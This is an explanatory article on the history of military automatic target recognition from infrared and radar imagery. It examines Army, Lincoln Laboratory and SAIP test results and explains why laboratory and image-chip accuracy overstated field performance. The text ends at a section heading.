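# Automatic Target Recognition from the 1980s to the 2010s: Why Laboratory Accuracy Did Not Carry Over to the Field

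## What does an automatic target recognizer do, and how is it scored?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of computers to find and name military objects in sensor data. The objects are mostly vehicles, such as tanks, trucks, guns and mobile missile launchers. The data come from thermal cameras and radars on helicopters, aircraft, drones and missiles. American engineers had worked on the problem since about 1960, and from the 1980s the armed services and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, tested a long series of recognizers.

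The services wanted speed most. In the 1986 survey *Automatic Target Recognition*, Bhanu gave the example of pilots who fly fast and low at night or in bad weather and have little time to study a thermal image. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) cited Army measurements showing that machine assistance cut the time to acquire a target to about a tenth.

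Image analysts faced a different problem, the volume of imagery. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) report in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* that seven analysts and a supervisor typically took about thirty minutes to turn imagery into a report on enemy vehicles. With SAIP, a DARPA system that marked likely targets for them, two analysts and a supervisor could produce a report in five minutes. The need for such help was about to grow, because designers expected the Global Hawk drone to image 140,000 square kilometers in a day, an area roughly the size of North Korea.

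The most ambitious use was a missile that picks its target after launch. It has to find the candidates in the scene, choose one, track it and select the point to hit, without anyone needing to see the image. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, called acceptable performance of this kind "still an unattainable goal". The Army's nearer-term aim was aided target recognition, in which the machine marks candidates and a person makes the final decision. A false alarm takes a few seconds of an operator's attention in aided recognition, but it may waste an autonomous missile's one shot or kill the wrong people. A missed target can be just as bad in either case, because an analyst with too much imagery to search will probably never look where the machine left no mark.

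### From image to label

Most recognizers first apply a crude test that takes little processing, then do a more demanding comparison with stored views of targets only at the few places that pass. Comparing every patch of an image with every stored view of every target would take a prohibitive amount of processing, as Dudgeon and Lacoss pointed out in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993).

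A radar recognizer from Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center at MIT, shows the steps. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, split the work into three stages. The first is detection. For each test pixel the computer takes a ring of ground around it, with a gap in between so that no part of a target gets into the ring, and calculates the average brightness μ and the standard deviation σ of that ground. The pixel, with brightness X, counts as a possible target if

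(X − μ) / σ > K

where K is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose the surrounding grass has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. A pixel of brightness 42 then scores 4.4 and passes a threshold of 3.5. Put the same pixel among rocks and bushes with the same average but a standard deviation of 10, and it scores 2.2 and fails. The vehicle has not changed at all. Engineers call this a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, which is a little optimistic: the rate stays constant if the brightness of the clutter (everything in the scene that is not a target) follows a bell curve, and in sharp radar images it usually doesn't.

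The computer next groups neighboring bright pixels and cuts out a 120-foot square of ground, called an image chip, around each group. In the second stage, discrimination, the computer finds the object's position and orientation by sliding and rotating a vehicle-sized rectangle over the chip until it holds as much radar energy as possible. It then measures features, which are numbers that summarize the object, such as the share of the energy that comes from the brightest 5% of points. That share is high for vehicles, whose strong echoes come from a few spots, and lower for trees. In the third stage, template matching, the computer compares each surviving chip with stored reference images of a tank, an armored personnel carrier and a howitzer, 72 views of each, and assigns the label of the best match, or "clutter" if no match is good enough. Over five square kilometers of test ground, false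 alarms fell from about 30 per square kilometer after the first stage to 3 after the second and 0.3 after the third.

Infrared recognizers of the early 1980s had a step between detection and classification called segmentation. As Ratches and colleagues describe it, the computer found edges in the region the detector had picked out, joined them into a closed outline, and filled it in to make a silhouette. It then measured features of the silhouette, such as its perimeter or its ratio of height to length, and a statistical classifier compared those numbers with the numbers for known targets. The result depended on an accurate outline. If a bush covers the lower half of a tank, the silhouette and its ratio are wrong, and the label is likely to be wrong too. Template matching needs no outline. Model-based recognition, a later approach, replaces the stored pictures used in template matching with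 predictions. The computer picks a candidate vehicle and pose, predicts from a physical model how that vehicle would look, and compares the prediction with the image.

How much the final label says depends on the task, and the Army distinguished four levels:

- Detection: something in the image is a target and not background.
- Classification: the target has tracks or wheels.
- Recognition: the tracked vehicle is a tank, a personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun.
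- Identification: the tank is a Soviet T-72 or an American M1.

Each level needs finer detail than the one above it. Tests with human observers in the 1950s showed that a person needs to resolve about one pair of lines across an object's smaller dimension to detect it, four to recognize it and eight to identify it. Engineers never used these terms consistently, as Dudgeon and Lacoss complained. Radar engineers say "classification" for any sorting by type, so the Lincoln Laboratory "classifier" did what the Army would call recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still divides the field into detection and classification. To interpret a "classification" score, a reader therefore needs to know which vehicles the recognizer had to tell apart.

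### Three kinds of sensor data

A forward-looking infrared (FLIR) camera images the heat that a scene gives off. A tank that has just been driving may appear bright, but one colder than the ground behind it appears dark, and one at about the same temperature as the ground nearly disappears. Ratches lists the time of day, the season, rain, camouflage, and whether the vehicle is parked, moving or firing among the things that alter its thermal signature, the pattern it produces in the sensor. The tank's shape in the image also changes with the viewing angle and the direction of the turret. The camera doesn't measure distance, so without a rangefinder the computer has to estimate how far away an object is before it can calculate how many pixels long a tank should be.

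Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path into a detailed image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud, and unlike in an infrared image, a vehicle's size does not shrink with distance. But a SAR image looks little like a photograph. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, explain that man-made surfaces reflect microwaves much as a mirror reflects light. The corner of a truck bed, where two walls meet the floor, can show up as a bright point while a flat panel next to it sends back almost nothing. Some points fade and others appear when a turret turns, a hatch opens or the aspect angle (the direction from which the radar sees the vehicle around its vertical axis) changes slightly. The shadows change with the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks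 down), and nearby objects add echoes. Shaw, an engineer at Wright State University, wrote in 1998 that recognition from SAR images degrades considerably when the targets move.

For moving vehicles, engineers turned to high-range-resolution (HRR) profiles. A profile is a one-dimensional plot of echo strength along the line of sight, from the near end of the vehicle to the far end. *1D HRR data analysis and ATR assessment* (Williams, Gross and colleagues, 1998) notes that a vehicle's motion shifts the frequency of its echo, which lets the radar separate the vehicle from the ground. But the profile changes quickly with aspect angle. At X-band, a common radar band with a wavelength of about three centimeters, profiles of a typical ground vehicle stop resembling each other once the angle changes by more than 0.1 degree, according to *Optimum tracking and target identification using GMTI and HRR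 profiles* (Levin and Kay, 2000). A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If two reflecting points are three meters apart on opposite sides of a vehicle, a turn of 0.1 degree moves one about five millimeters closer to the radar relative to the other. This changes the round trip by about a centimeter, or a third of a wavelength, which is enough to change whether the two echoes reinforce or cancel each other. A full circle contains 3,600 such steps, whereas the Lincoln Laboratory classifier covered the circle with 72 SAR templates.

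### Detections, false alarms and wrong names

Testers score a detector against ground truth, a record of where each target was. They draw a box around each true position, then count a mark inside a box as a detection and a mark anywhere else as a false alarm. The probability of detection is the fraction of targets that the recognizer marked. For most airborne sensors, the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per square kilometer searched. For ground sensors, whose view extends to the horizon, it is the number per square degree of view.

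The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold, and a designer can improve either one by making the other worse. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, illustrated this with a detector that uses height alone to pick out the boys in a mixed group of boys and girls. With the threshold at 6 feet 3 inches, the detector finds 5% of the boys and mistakes no girls for boys. At 6 feet 1 inch, it finds 20% of the boys and mistakes 1% of the girls for boys. If the threshold keeps dropping, the detector eventually finds 99% of the boys but also mistakes 90% of the girls for boys. A plot of all these pairs is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the user chooses which point on it to operate at. Dougherty called any claim that gives only one of the two rates meaningless. The curve also depends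 on the group being tested. If the boys come from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team, the curve looks much better even though the detector has not improved.

A false-alarm rate that looks low on such a curve can still be too high in practice. At one false alarm per square kilometer, the area that Global Hawk's designers hoped to cover would produce 140,000 false alarms a day. The limits are tighter still for an aircraft hunting missile launchers, because it carries few weapons, can stay over the area for only so long, and has operators who can check only so many detections (Delanoy et al., 1993, *Machine Intelligent Automatic Recognition of Critical Mobile Targets in Laser Radar Imagery*).

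For the higher levels of discrimination, testers use a confusion matrix, which shows how often each true class received each label. In this invented example, the recognizer can label an object as a T-72 tank or an M1 tank, or reject it as neither. The test also includes a truck as a confuser, a vehicle that resembles a target but is not on the target list. Testers score the recognizer on 100 images of each vehicle, once with a low threshold for accepting a match and once with a high one.

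| True vehicle | Low threshold: T-72 | M1 | Rejected | High threshold: T-72 | M1 | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 70 | 3 | 27 |
| M1 | 12 | 80 | 8 | 4 | 66 | 30 |
| Truck | 25 | 15 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 90 |

With the low threshold, the recognizer identifies 165 of the 200 tanks correctly (82.5%) but calls 40% of the trucks tanks. The high threshold cuts the share of trucks called tanks to 10%, but the recognizer then identifies only 136 tanks correctly (68%). A developer could still report that accuracy rose from 88% (165 of 187) to 95% (136 of 143) by counting only the tanks that the recognizer gave a label, right or wrong. If the test also left out the trucks, the results would not show the low threshold's worst errors.

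Testers usually calculate these percentages only for targets that the detector has already found. If the detector finds 80% of the tanks in a scene and the classifier labels 82.5% of those correctly, the whole system has found and correctly labeled 66% of the tanks.

### Operating conditions, laboratory and field

Developers take a recognizer's templates from training data and use the same data to choose its features and set its thresholds. Testers then need different images, because a template matcher should score almost perfectly on the images that supplied its templates. (Lincoln Laboratory ran that test to check its code.) The strictest tests use sequestered data, which the developers have never seen. But even new images can be nearly as easy as the training images if they closely resemble them, such as a second picture of the same tank in the same field with the viewing angle changed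 by one degree.

Engineers call the differences that do matter "operating conditions." In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a 2004 paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross sort them into three groups. Target conditions include the vehicle's type and version, the position of its turret and hatches, and anything its crew has attached to it. Sensor conditions include the depression angle and noise. Environmental conditions include the terrain, weather and nearby objects. Researchers in MSTAR, a DARPA and Air Force radar program of the 1990s, listed departures from the program's training conditions and called them "extended operating conditions."

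Combining 72 aspect angles, four depression angles, 36 turret positions, and fuel drums either on or off gives a single type of tank 20,736 possible appearances, and tree cover adds more. No collection of training images covers them all, so someone has to choose a sample. Ratches reports that government evaluators and industrial developers usually fought over the choice.

"Laboratory" and "field" are the two ends of a spectrum of test conditions. At the laboratory end, the tester controls the conditions and keeps them close to those of training, as with the Army's scale model of a landscape with painted miniature vehicles. A turntable test is a step closer to the field because it uses a real vehicle and a real sensor, though usually with nothing around the vehicle. On an instrumented range, an aircraft flies over real vehicles at surveyed positions on real ground. Operational tests come closest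 to the field, where soldiers use the equipment and an enemy decides where the vehicles go and what covers them.

An outdoor test can still closely resemble a laboratory test. In the fall of 1995, an aircraft imaged rows of military vehicles at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama for the MSTAR program. The tanks and radar were real, but the vehicles stood in the open at known positions, and engineers took the templates and test images from the same collection.

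## How did infrared recognizers perform in the Army's own tests?

The Army ran its longest series of infrared tests indoors, at its night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s it evaluated more than 75 recognizer versions, and Ratches and colleagues summarized the results in 1997. Many developers kept their algorithms secret and much of the data was classified, so the summary describes the recognizers by general type and gives few individual scores.

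### A battlefield on a tabletop

The test scenes came from a terrain board, a model landscape built at 1:400 scale, on which a seven-meter tank is less than two centimeters long. The laboratory recorded the board in visible and near-infrared light with a television camera instead of a thermal camera. The staff painted the vehicles, rocks and trees by hand so that the picture looked like thermal imagery once they had swapped black and white.

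The board let testers put the same vehicles in the same places, with the same contrast, years after the first test. This is nearly impossible outdoors, where a vehicle's heat pattern changes with the weather and the hour. If a recognizer from 1992 beat one from 1986 on the same scenes, the scenes could not be the reason. Ratches and colleagues wanted the board for such comparisons and did not offer its scores as estimates of field performance. They did report several experiments in which recognizers performed equally well on the board and on matching thermal images, but Ratches later warned that false alarms on simulated imagery can differ greatly from those on real imagery.

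### Outlines and hand-picked features

The recognizers of the early 1980s reduced each object to a silhouette. They found patches of the image that contrasted strongly enough with the ground around them, outlined the object in each patch and measured features of its shape.

The computer identified a silhouette by treating it as a point on a graph with one axis per feature. Developers had already plotted the silhouettes of known vehicles on the same graph, and the classifier labeled the new point according to where it fell. A "nearest neighbor" classifier, for example, finds the closest known points and uses their most common label.

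Suppose tanks in the training images have a height-to-length ratio near 0.4 and trucks near 0.5. A new silhouette with a ratio of 0.41 is labeled "tank". But if the same tank turns until it mostly faces the camera, its silhouette shrinks in length, the ratio rises to about 0.5, and it is labeled "truck". Adding features helps only if they still differ between tanks and trucks as the view changes. Designers picked features by intuition, without analyzing how the scene produced the image, and Ratches and colleagues blamed this for most of the problems.

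The infrared recognizers performed poorly. In low clutter, they never detected more than 70% of the targets. In the recognition test, they had to sort vehicles into three classes (the M60 tank, the M113 armored personnel carrier and the M35 truck), and they did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Performance fell further when the images contained targets or conditions that were not in the training set.

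The tests of 1984 and 1986 used scenes without clutter because the recognizers produced too many false alarms otherwise. Even in these scenes, the recognizers could not reliably tell a tank from a truck, so clutter can't explain their failure to recognize vehicles in those years.

### Template matchers, noise and clutter

From 1988 the laboratory tested template matchers. The computer first slid a target-sized window, set inside a larger one, across the image and marked places where the contents of the inner window stood out from their surroundings. It then compared the inner window with stored pictures of each target, adjusted for distance and viewing angle, and took the label from the picture with the smallest average squared difference in brightness.

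Detection rose to about 80% in low to medium clutter. Recognition improved more, to roughly 70% in the three-class test, while false alarms remained high. The template matchers were tested on harder scenes than the recognizers of 1984 and 1986, so comparing the scores understates the progress.

The laboratory compared how eight recognizers of very different designs performed as the signal-to-noise ratio changed, defined here as the difference in brightness between target and background divided by the camera's random noise. Each recognizer's detection rate rose with the ratio until it reached about five, then leveled off. For the recognizers with the fewest false alarms, detection rates dropped sharply below a ratio of four or five. Others still detected fainter targets, but only because their thresholds were low enough to let in many false alarms. Ratches and colleagues had no theoretical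 explanation for why such different designs would level off at about the same ratio.

Clutter hurt performance more, lowering the best achievable detection rate by up to 40% in tests of one modern template matcher. Sharper images generally helped, but in high clutter, detection also declined at the sharp end of the range. The added detail made it harder for the computer to separate the vehicle from a neighboring object.

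### The same images for machines and people

Clare Walters, who ran much of the laboratory's testing, gave the same lightly cluttered images to recognizers and to human observers. The observers had to name every vehicle they detected and could not answer "don't know". As usual, the accuracy figures count only detected vehicles.

| Measure | Recognizers: average (range) | People: average (range) |
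|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0.688 (0.604–0.869) | 0.683 (0.520–0.833) |
| False alarms per square degree | 8.195 (3.532–13.323) | 0.234 (0.017–0.900) |
| Accuracy with three classes | 0.705 (0.541–0.732) | 0.663 (0.343–0.798) |
| Accuracy with eight classes | 0.289 (0.268–0.353) | 0.586 (0.298–0.814) |

The recognizers and the people each found a little over two-thirds of the vehicles, but the recognizers made 35 times as many marks on things that were not vehicles. In a camera view of 1.5 by 2 degrees, the average recognizer would make about 25 of these false marks and the average person fewer than one. Even the recognizer with the fewest false marks made about four times as many as the person with the most. If the threshold had been raised enough to remove the false marks, the recognizers would have found fewer vehicles than the people did.

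With three classes, the recognizers did slightly better than the people, whose scores ranged from near chance to 80%. With eight classes, where guessing would give 12.5%, the recognizers got 29% right and the people 59%. Multiplying these scores by the detection rates gives a rough estimate that, out of 100 vehicles, the average recognizer would find and correctly name about 20, and the average person about 40.

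People and the recognizers also made different mistakes. People correctly identified the M60 tank 77% of the time, while the recognizers did so 17% of the time. The recognizers called it an M163, an air-defense gun on a personnel carrier's chassis, slightly more often than they called it an M60. People tended to confuse vehicles that look alike, such as the M163 and the M113, which share a chassis. The recognizers also confused similar vehicles, but they labeled 15% of M1 tanks as trucks, which people did only 1% of the time. Ratches and colleagues suspected that the recognizers relied on different features than people do.

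The imbalance in false alarms persisted in Weber (2005), *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection*, which tested people and the Army laboratory's benchmark detector on difficult thermal images of natural terrain. The detector found most of the targets that people found, but with many more false alarms at any useful setting. Its confidence scores did not reliably indicate which detections were correct, so raising the threshold could not remove the false alarms without also losing correct detections.

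### Results from real thermal images

Published scores on real thermal images are scarcer. *Multi-Sensor Feature Level Fusion* (1991), Rockwell International's final report on a recognizer it built under an Army contract, gives one detailed set. The first group of images showed jeeps, trucks, personnel carriers and two types of tank, mostly about a kilometer away. Some vehicles stood in the open, others stood along a tree line, and some partly hid one another.

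In the camera's narrow view, the recognizer detected 60% of 834 vehicles. Of the detected vehicles, it put 58% into the right group (tank, personnel carrier or truck), against 33% by chance, and identified the exact type of 47%, against 20% by chance. So overall it found and identified about 28% of the vehicles. In the wide view, where each vehicle covered fewer pixels, detection fell to 42% and identification to 31%, so the recognizer found and identified only about 13% of all vehicles.

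The recognizer raised only one false alarm for every four narrow images, far fewer than the recognizers on the terrain board. But Rockwell had used these images to develop the algorithms, so the scores are closer to training results than to results on new scenes. Rockwell also supplied simulated radar measurements of distance with the images. The government scored the recognizer on a separate set of test images, but Rockwell's report does not include those results.

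A second group of images was much easier to search. Each showed a single vehicle, generally in low clutter, and the set included a view of each vehicle at every five degrees of rotation. The recognizer, which used ten stored models, detected 92% of the vehicles but identified only 37% of those it detected.

Rockwell also ran a test that helps explain why the terrain-board scores fell so far between three classes and eight. Staff drew boxes around 210 vehicles by hand, which removed detection errors. The recognizer identified 67% of the vehicles when it had five models to choose from, but only 43% of the same vehicles in the same images when it had ten. With more models, it had more wrong answers available, and some of them matched the image better than the right one did.

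In a later Army project, described in *Automated Target Acquisition for the DEMO III Program*, Der, Chan and colleagues (2002) developed a detector for a robotic scout vehicle using images taken in April at Fort Hunter Liggett, California. They tested it on images from Michigan in August and from Yuma, Arizona, in July. The Michigan images were about as difficult as the training images, but the Yuma images were much harder. The detector's most important feature was the brightest pixel in a vehicle-sized area, and in the July desert many patches of ground looked hotter than the vehicles. Der and colleagues concluded that the detector was not especially sensitive to the background it had trained on. This is reasonable, since a hot desert would probably trouble any detector that looks for warm objects, but a crew in Yuma would get the same poor results whatever the cause.

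The recognizer had to choose among four labels, two for vehicles and two for kinds of heated plywood target board. Its training images came from other cameras or earlier versions of the camera used in the test. On 109 new images from Fort Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania, it was right 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The test images were favorable, because the team had kept only those in which the target was almost fully visible and sharp enough for a person to recognize. Even so, the recognizer labeled 17 of the 64 personnel carriers as plywood boards.

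The best-documented airborne trial is also one of the least informative. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes 29 test flights in 1993, for which the Air Force put a recognizer into the infrared targeting pod of an F-16 fighter. On each flight the pilot attacked a group of vehicles twice with the recognizer's help and twice without it. On the assisted passes the recognizer picked targets in order of confidence, and the pilot had orders to follow its recommendations. The Air Force classified the specific results, and Turner adds that the trials were too few and too loosely controlled to establish more than trends. One trend favored the recognizer, which seemed to do best at long range, where pilots' ability to detect targets dropped sharply.

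The Air Force then used video from the flights to test three recognizers in the laboratory. The video came from humid, wooded Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and dry, open Edwards Air Force Base in California. Comparing the recognizers with people across such different settings would have been valuable, but Turner published only the human results.

### The missing measure of clutter

All these results depend on how cluttered the scenes were, which nobody could quantify. Trained observers at the night-vision laboratory rated the clutter in each scene as low, medium or high.

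Researchers tried to replace the observers' judgment with a formula. One formula divided the difference in brightness between the target and its background by the typical variation in the clutter's brightness. Another measured the texture of the background. Neither worked well, and Ratches and colleagues explained why with an example from the American desert. In a thermal image, a cactus looks like a person, so the desert is highly cluttered for someone searching for soldiers. It has very little clutter for someone searching for vehicles, because nothing there looks like a vehicle. The background is identical in both searches, so a formula that uses only the background must give the same answer for both.

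Rockwell's results show that a measure can fail to predict a recognizer's performance even when it takes the target into account. The company calculated three measures of how strongly each vehicle stood out from the ground around it, to estimate how well its recognizer would do. It had two sets of single-vehicle images, with five types of vehicle in each. By all three measures, the vehicles in the second set stood out more. Yet the recognizer detected 90% of them, compared with 96% in the first set. When given hand-drawn boxes and ten models to choose from, it identified 32% in the second set and 43% in the first. The vehicles in the second set may have been easier to confuse with one another, which the three measures did not cover.

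Ratches and colleagues suggested sliding a picture of the target across the scene and measuring how often parts of the scene resembled it. This would at least distinguish searching for soldiers from searching for vehicles, but it would give a different value for every target, and presumably for every viewing angle and temperature.

Without a measure of clutter, a detection rate of 80% "in medium clutter" describes only the scenes in which the Army tested the recognizer. To find out whether a valley in another country counts as medium clutter for the same recognizer, testers have to collect images there and repeat the test. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem in studies of human observers by telling them to respond only when nearly certain, which kept false alarms rare, but testers could not avoid it this way with recognizers.

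### Adding radar and lasers

Distance is very useful for rejecting false alarms, but a thermal camera can't measure it. A seven-meter vehicle one kilometer away spans about 0.4 degrees. If a radar or laser shows that an object spanning the same angle is three kilometers away, the object must be about 21 meters long, and the computer can discard it. A second sensor also responds to different properties of the scene. A sun-warmed rock may look like a vehicle in a thermal image but reflect radar quite differently.

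The Army tested combinations of sensors from the air, using a thermal camera, a laser radar that measured distance, and a 35-gigahertz radar. The computer aligned the measurements pixel by pixel and combined features from two sensors before it made a decision. Ratches and colleagues found that over desert, at various times of day and night, pairing the camera with either the laser radar or the 35-gigahertz radar cut false alarms almost tenfold compared with the camera alone, and improved detection and recognition. Over farmland and woods, pairing the camera with the 35-gigahertz radar improved detection and recognition somewhat and again cut false alarms significantly.

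These were the largest gains in the Army's published infrared record, and they came from flights over real ground. Ratches and colleagues warned against concluding that the false-alarm problem was solved, and left the details in the classified literature. The published curve for the desert test uses a normalized scale, so it shows the relative improvement but not how many false alarms remained. If the same tenfold cut applied to the average recognizer on the terrain board, it would leave about 0.8 false alarms per square degree, still more than three times the human average. The Army had found the combination by intuition and trial and error, and had no theory to predict this gain or how much another pair of sensors, or another landscape, would help.

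### What operators gained, and why they might switch it off

A recognizer that makes more mistakes than a person can still be useful if it saves time. De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, put twelve Army Apache pilots in a helicopter simulator. Each pilot rose from behind cover, searched for vehicles and sent a list of targets. Pilots who searched by hand were exposed for an average of 258 seconds. With a simulated recognizer, they were exposed for 37 to 61 seconds, because the computer scanned the area quickly and they could drop back behind cover to check its detections.

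The time for the whole task improved much less. With a simulated recognizer that used infrared alone, pilots took as long to finish the list as they did by hand, partly because they had to reject many false alarms. With one that combined infrared and radar, which the researchers had programmed to give fewer false alarms, they finished about 20% sooner.

Those savings depended on a hypothetical recognizer that, in its worst setting, produced about 20 false alarms in a scan of 270 square degrees. At the average rate on the terrain board, the same scan would produce about 2,200. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pilots would benefit from an accurate recognizer, but weak evidence that they would have benefited from the ones the Army had tested. Users would probably also stop using a recognizer that performed badly enough. *User acceptance of intelligent avionics* describes two experiments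 with an emulated recognizer in which people saw little tactical value in the aid once its performance fell below a certain level.

When Ratches reviewed the field again in 2011, recognizers that compared shapes with templates or stored models gave useful performance in low to medium clutter. They did better from aircraft than from the ground because a vehicle seen from above has a simpler shape and fewer similar objects around it, and the aircraft's known altitude makes the vehicle's distance easier to estimate. Two simpler methods, change detection and moving-target indication, had also had some success in surveillance. Change detection compares new images of a place with old ones and marks whatever has appeared or disappeared. Moving-target indication picks out objects in motion, and it worked from aircraft and from stationary positions on the ground. On a moving ground vehicle, the computer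 had trouble separating the target's motion from the vehicle's.

The difficult case was still the one the terrain board had represented, in which a soldier or vehicle crew on the ground looks for stationary targets in a natural landscape. Medium to heavy clutter still caused an unacceptable number of false alarms, and recognizers were still much worse at recognition and identification than at detection. Ratches did not expect better cameras to help, because existing ones were already close to their physical limits, and thought fully automatic recognition might never be possible.

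Ratches also reported that false alarms in ground combat could be so frequent that the operator would turn the aid off. Checking them takes time, which the aid is supposed to save. Acting on one can be worse, because a tank that fires at a false target reveals its position and may draw return fire.

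## Why does accuracy on centered image chips overstate performance across a whole scene?

Rockwell's staff drew boxes around vehicles by hand, so the recognizer did not have to find them. Radar engineers also skip this step whenever they test a classifier on image chips that each show one vehicle at the center. Such a test measures how often the classifier identifies a vehicle correctly once someone has found it. A recognizer on a surveillance aircraft first has to find a few vehicles in many square kilometers of ground, and a chip test leaves out most of the mistakes it can make during that search.

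A whole scene offers far more chances for false alarms than a set of image chips. A tank covers about 25 square meters, so a square kilometer contains about 40,000 tank-sized patches of ground. A recognizer that raises one false alarm in every ten square kilometers therefore makes about one such error per 400,000 patches, a rate too low to measure with a few hundred chips. Nearly all the patches are clutter because, as Dudgeon and Lacoss noted in The Lincoln Laboratory Journal, targets are sparse compared with the land around them.

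A test on centered chips removes:

- the search, because every chip already contains an object worth examining;
- most clutter, because whoever cut out the chips left behind the rocks, sheds and treelines that a detector would also have marked;
- location error, because the vehicle sits where the templates expect it;
- partial views, in which a tree hides half the vehicle or the edge of the chip cuts it off;
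- in many tests, the answer "none of these", because every chip shows a vehicle on the target list.

These errors accumulate in a complete system. El-Darymli and colleagues write in their review that if the detector fails, the later stages fail too.

Erteza (2021), in *SIS-AOP*, drew a similar contrast in describing a Sandia National Laboratories system for finding vehicles in large radar images. Developers can collect enough labeled examples of particular vehicles and sites to recognize those vehicles there, but they can't collect enough to find any vehicle, at any orientation, in a large scene, because the background keeps changing and buildings, bushes, dirt mounds and rock edges can all look like vehicles. Sandia added a learned filter that cut false alarms by a factor of 10 in very easy scenes and 100 in the worst one, which suggests that the earlier stages had let many through.

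### Complete tests at Lincoln Laboratory

Lincoln Laboratory tested whole systems as well as classifiers, so its published results allow the two to be compared. Novak and colleagues tested the three-stage recognizer of 1993 on images of 339 targets, 162 of them under radar camouflage, and five square kilometers of clutter. Every uncamouflaged vehicle passed all three stages, but the team had used those same vehicles to set the thresholds, choosing values that let them all pass.

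The camouflaged vehicles were a real test, and the detector found 82% of them. After discrimination 75% were left, and after classification 70%. The classifier correctly named 85% of those remaining, so the system found and correctly named about 60% of all the camouflaged vehicles. The final false-alarm rate was 0.3 per square kilometer, or one or two false alarms in the area the team searched.

### Naming the vehicle

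The fullest comparison comes from Semi-Automated IMINT (image intelligence) Processing, or SAIP. Novak and colleagues tested its classifier on the 1995 images of eighteen vehicles at Redstone Arsenal. They made the templates from 72 views of each of ten vehicles and used images of the other eight for testing.

Six of the test vehicles were second and third examples of three types on the target list, the Soviet BMP-2 and American M2 infantry fighting vehicles and the T-72 tank. The other two, an M35 truck and an HMMWV (Humvee), were confusers, which the classifier was supposed to label "unknown". This test was stricter than one that used new pictures of the same ten vehicles and allowed no "unknown" answer.

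The overall scores count both correctly named targets and correctly rejected confusers as correct. The last two columns show them separately, using the counts in the confusion matrices.

| Chips | Overall score | Targets named correctly | Confusers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m resolution | 93.9% | 96% | 88% |
| 0.5 m resolution | 84.1% | 92% | 61% |
| 1.0 m resolution | 45.4% | 47% | 39% |
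| 1.0 m, sharpened by superresolution | 73.4% | 76% | 65% |
| 1.0 m, sharpened, fast two-stage version | 70.0% | 70% | 69% |

Even at 0.3-meter resolution, ordinary equipment affected recognition. One T-72 carried rear fuel drums that the T-72 in the templates lacked, and the classifier called 39 of its 255 images unknown. Another T-72 lacked the side skirts of the one in the templates, but the classifier called only 4 of its 251 images unknown. The drums led to missed detections, but the classifier never mistook either tank for another type of vehicle at this resolution.

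As the images got coarser, the classifier lost its ability to reject Humvees much sooner than its ability to identify targets. At 0.3 meters it rejected 187 of 244 Humvee images and labeled 37 of them as M113 personnel carriers. At 0.5 meters it still identified 92% of the targets correctly, but it rejected only 61 Humvee images and labeled 115 of them as M113s. At 1.0 meter it rejected 22. A test without confusers such as the Humvee would have shown only a slight decline between 0.3 and 0.5 meters.

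Novak and colleagues concluded that reliable classification of these vehicles needed a resolution of 0.5 meters or better. But Global Hawk's projected coverage of 140,000 square kilometers a day was based on 1.0-meter images. The radar could take sharper images of a smaller area, and SAIP let analysts order a second image at 0.3 meters. So the 93.9% figure applies to places that someone has already picked out, while the 45.4% figure applies to the search.

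To narrow the difference, the laboratory used superresolution, which processes the radar data to produce a sharper image than the standard method does. It sharpened 1.0-meter images to roughly 0.5-meter resolution. This computation alone raised the score from 45.4% to 73.4%, still eleven percentage points below the score for images that really had 0.5-meter resolution.

Superresolution also made classification slow. The computer compared each chip with ten vehicle types at 72 angles, sliding the chip up to 12 pixels in each direction to correct small alignment errors. With 625 positions to try, this took 450,000 comparisons per chip. The two-stage version first ran a quick comparison on the unsharpened image, which ranked the right type first only 48% of the time but in the top five 95% of the time. The computer then sharpened the chip and compared it with those five types at 18 likely angles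 and 81 positions, or 7,290 comparisons. This version ran about thirty times faster and scored 70.0%.

Ten types were also far fewer than SAIP would need. In *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) planned for thirty types, three depression angles and nine radar modes, among other variations, for a total of 349,920 templates. Model-based recognition was partly an attempt to avoid storing so many views. A longer target list would probably also have lowered the scores, as it did for Rockwell's recognizer.

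### Vehicles away from the center

The SAIP classifier tried 625 positions, so it could tolerate a vehicle that was slightly off-center. Many later classifiers, which are neural networks that learn their own features from labeled images, have no such step. If the vehicle is in the middle of every training image, a network may come to depend on that position.

In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Milligan (2026) tested for this weakness in a network trained on the public MSTAR chips. The network correctly classified 93% of new chips from the same collection, but 41% of images from another collection, ATRNet-STAR, in which the vehicles were offset from the center and rotated.

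Milligan attributes the drop to these modest changes and describes the work as preliminary. The comparison can't show how much the offset mattered, because the collection also changed, which may have changed the background cues inside the chips. The MSTAR results also cover seven classes, while the ATRNet-STAR results cover ten, including the T-72 and BMP-2, which are not among the seven. A network can't correctly classify vehicles from a class it wasn't trained on, so the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of moving the vehicles. A cleaner experiment would shift the original chips by a known number of pixels, change nothing else, and retest the same network.

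### Finding the vehicle first

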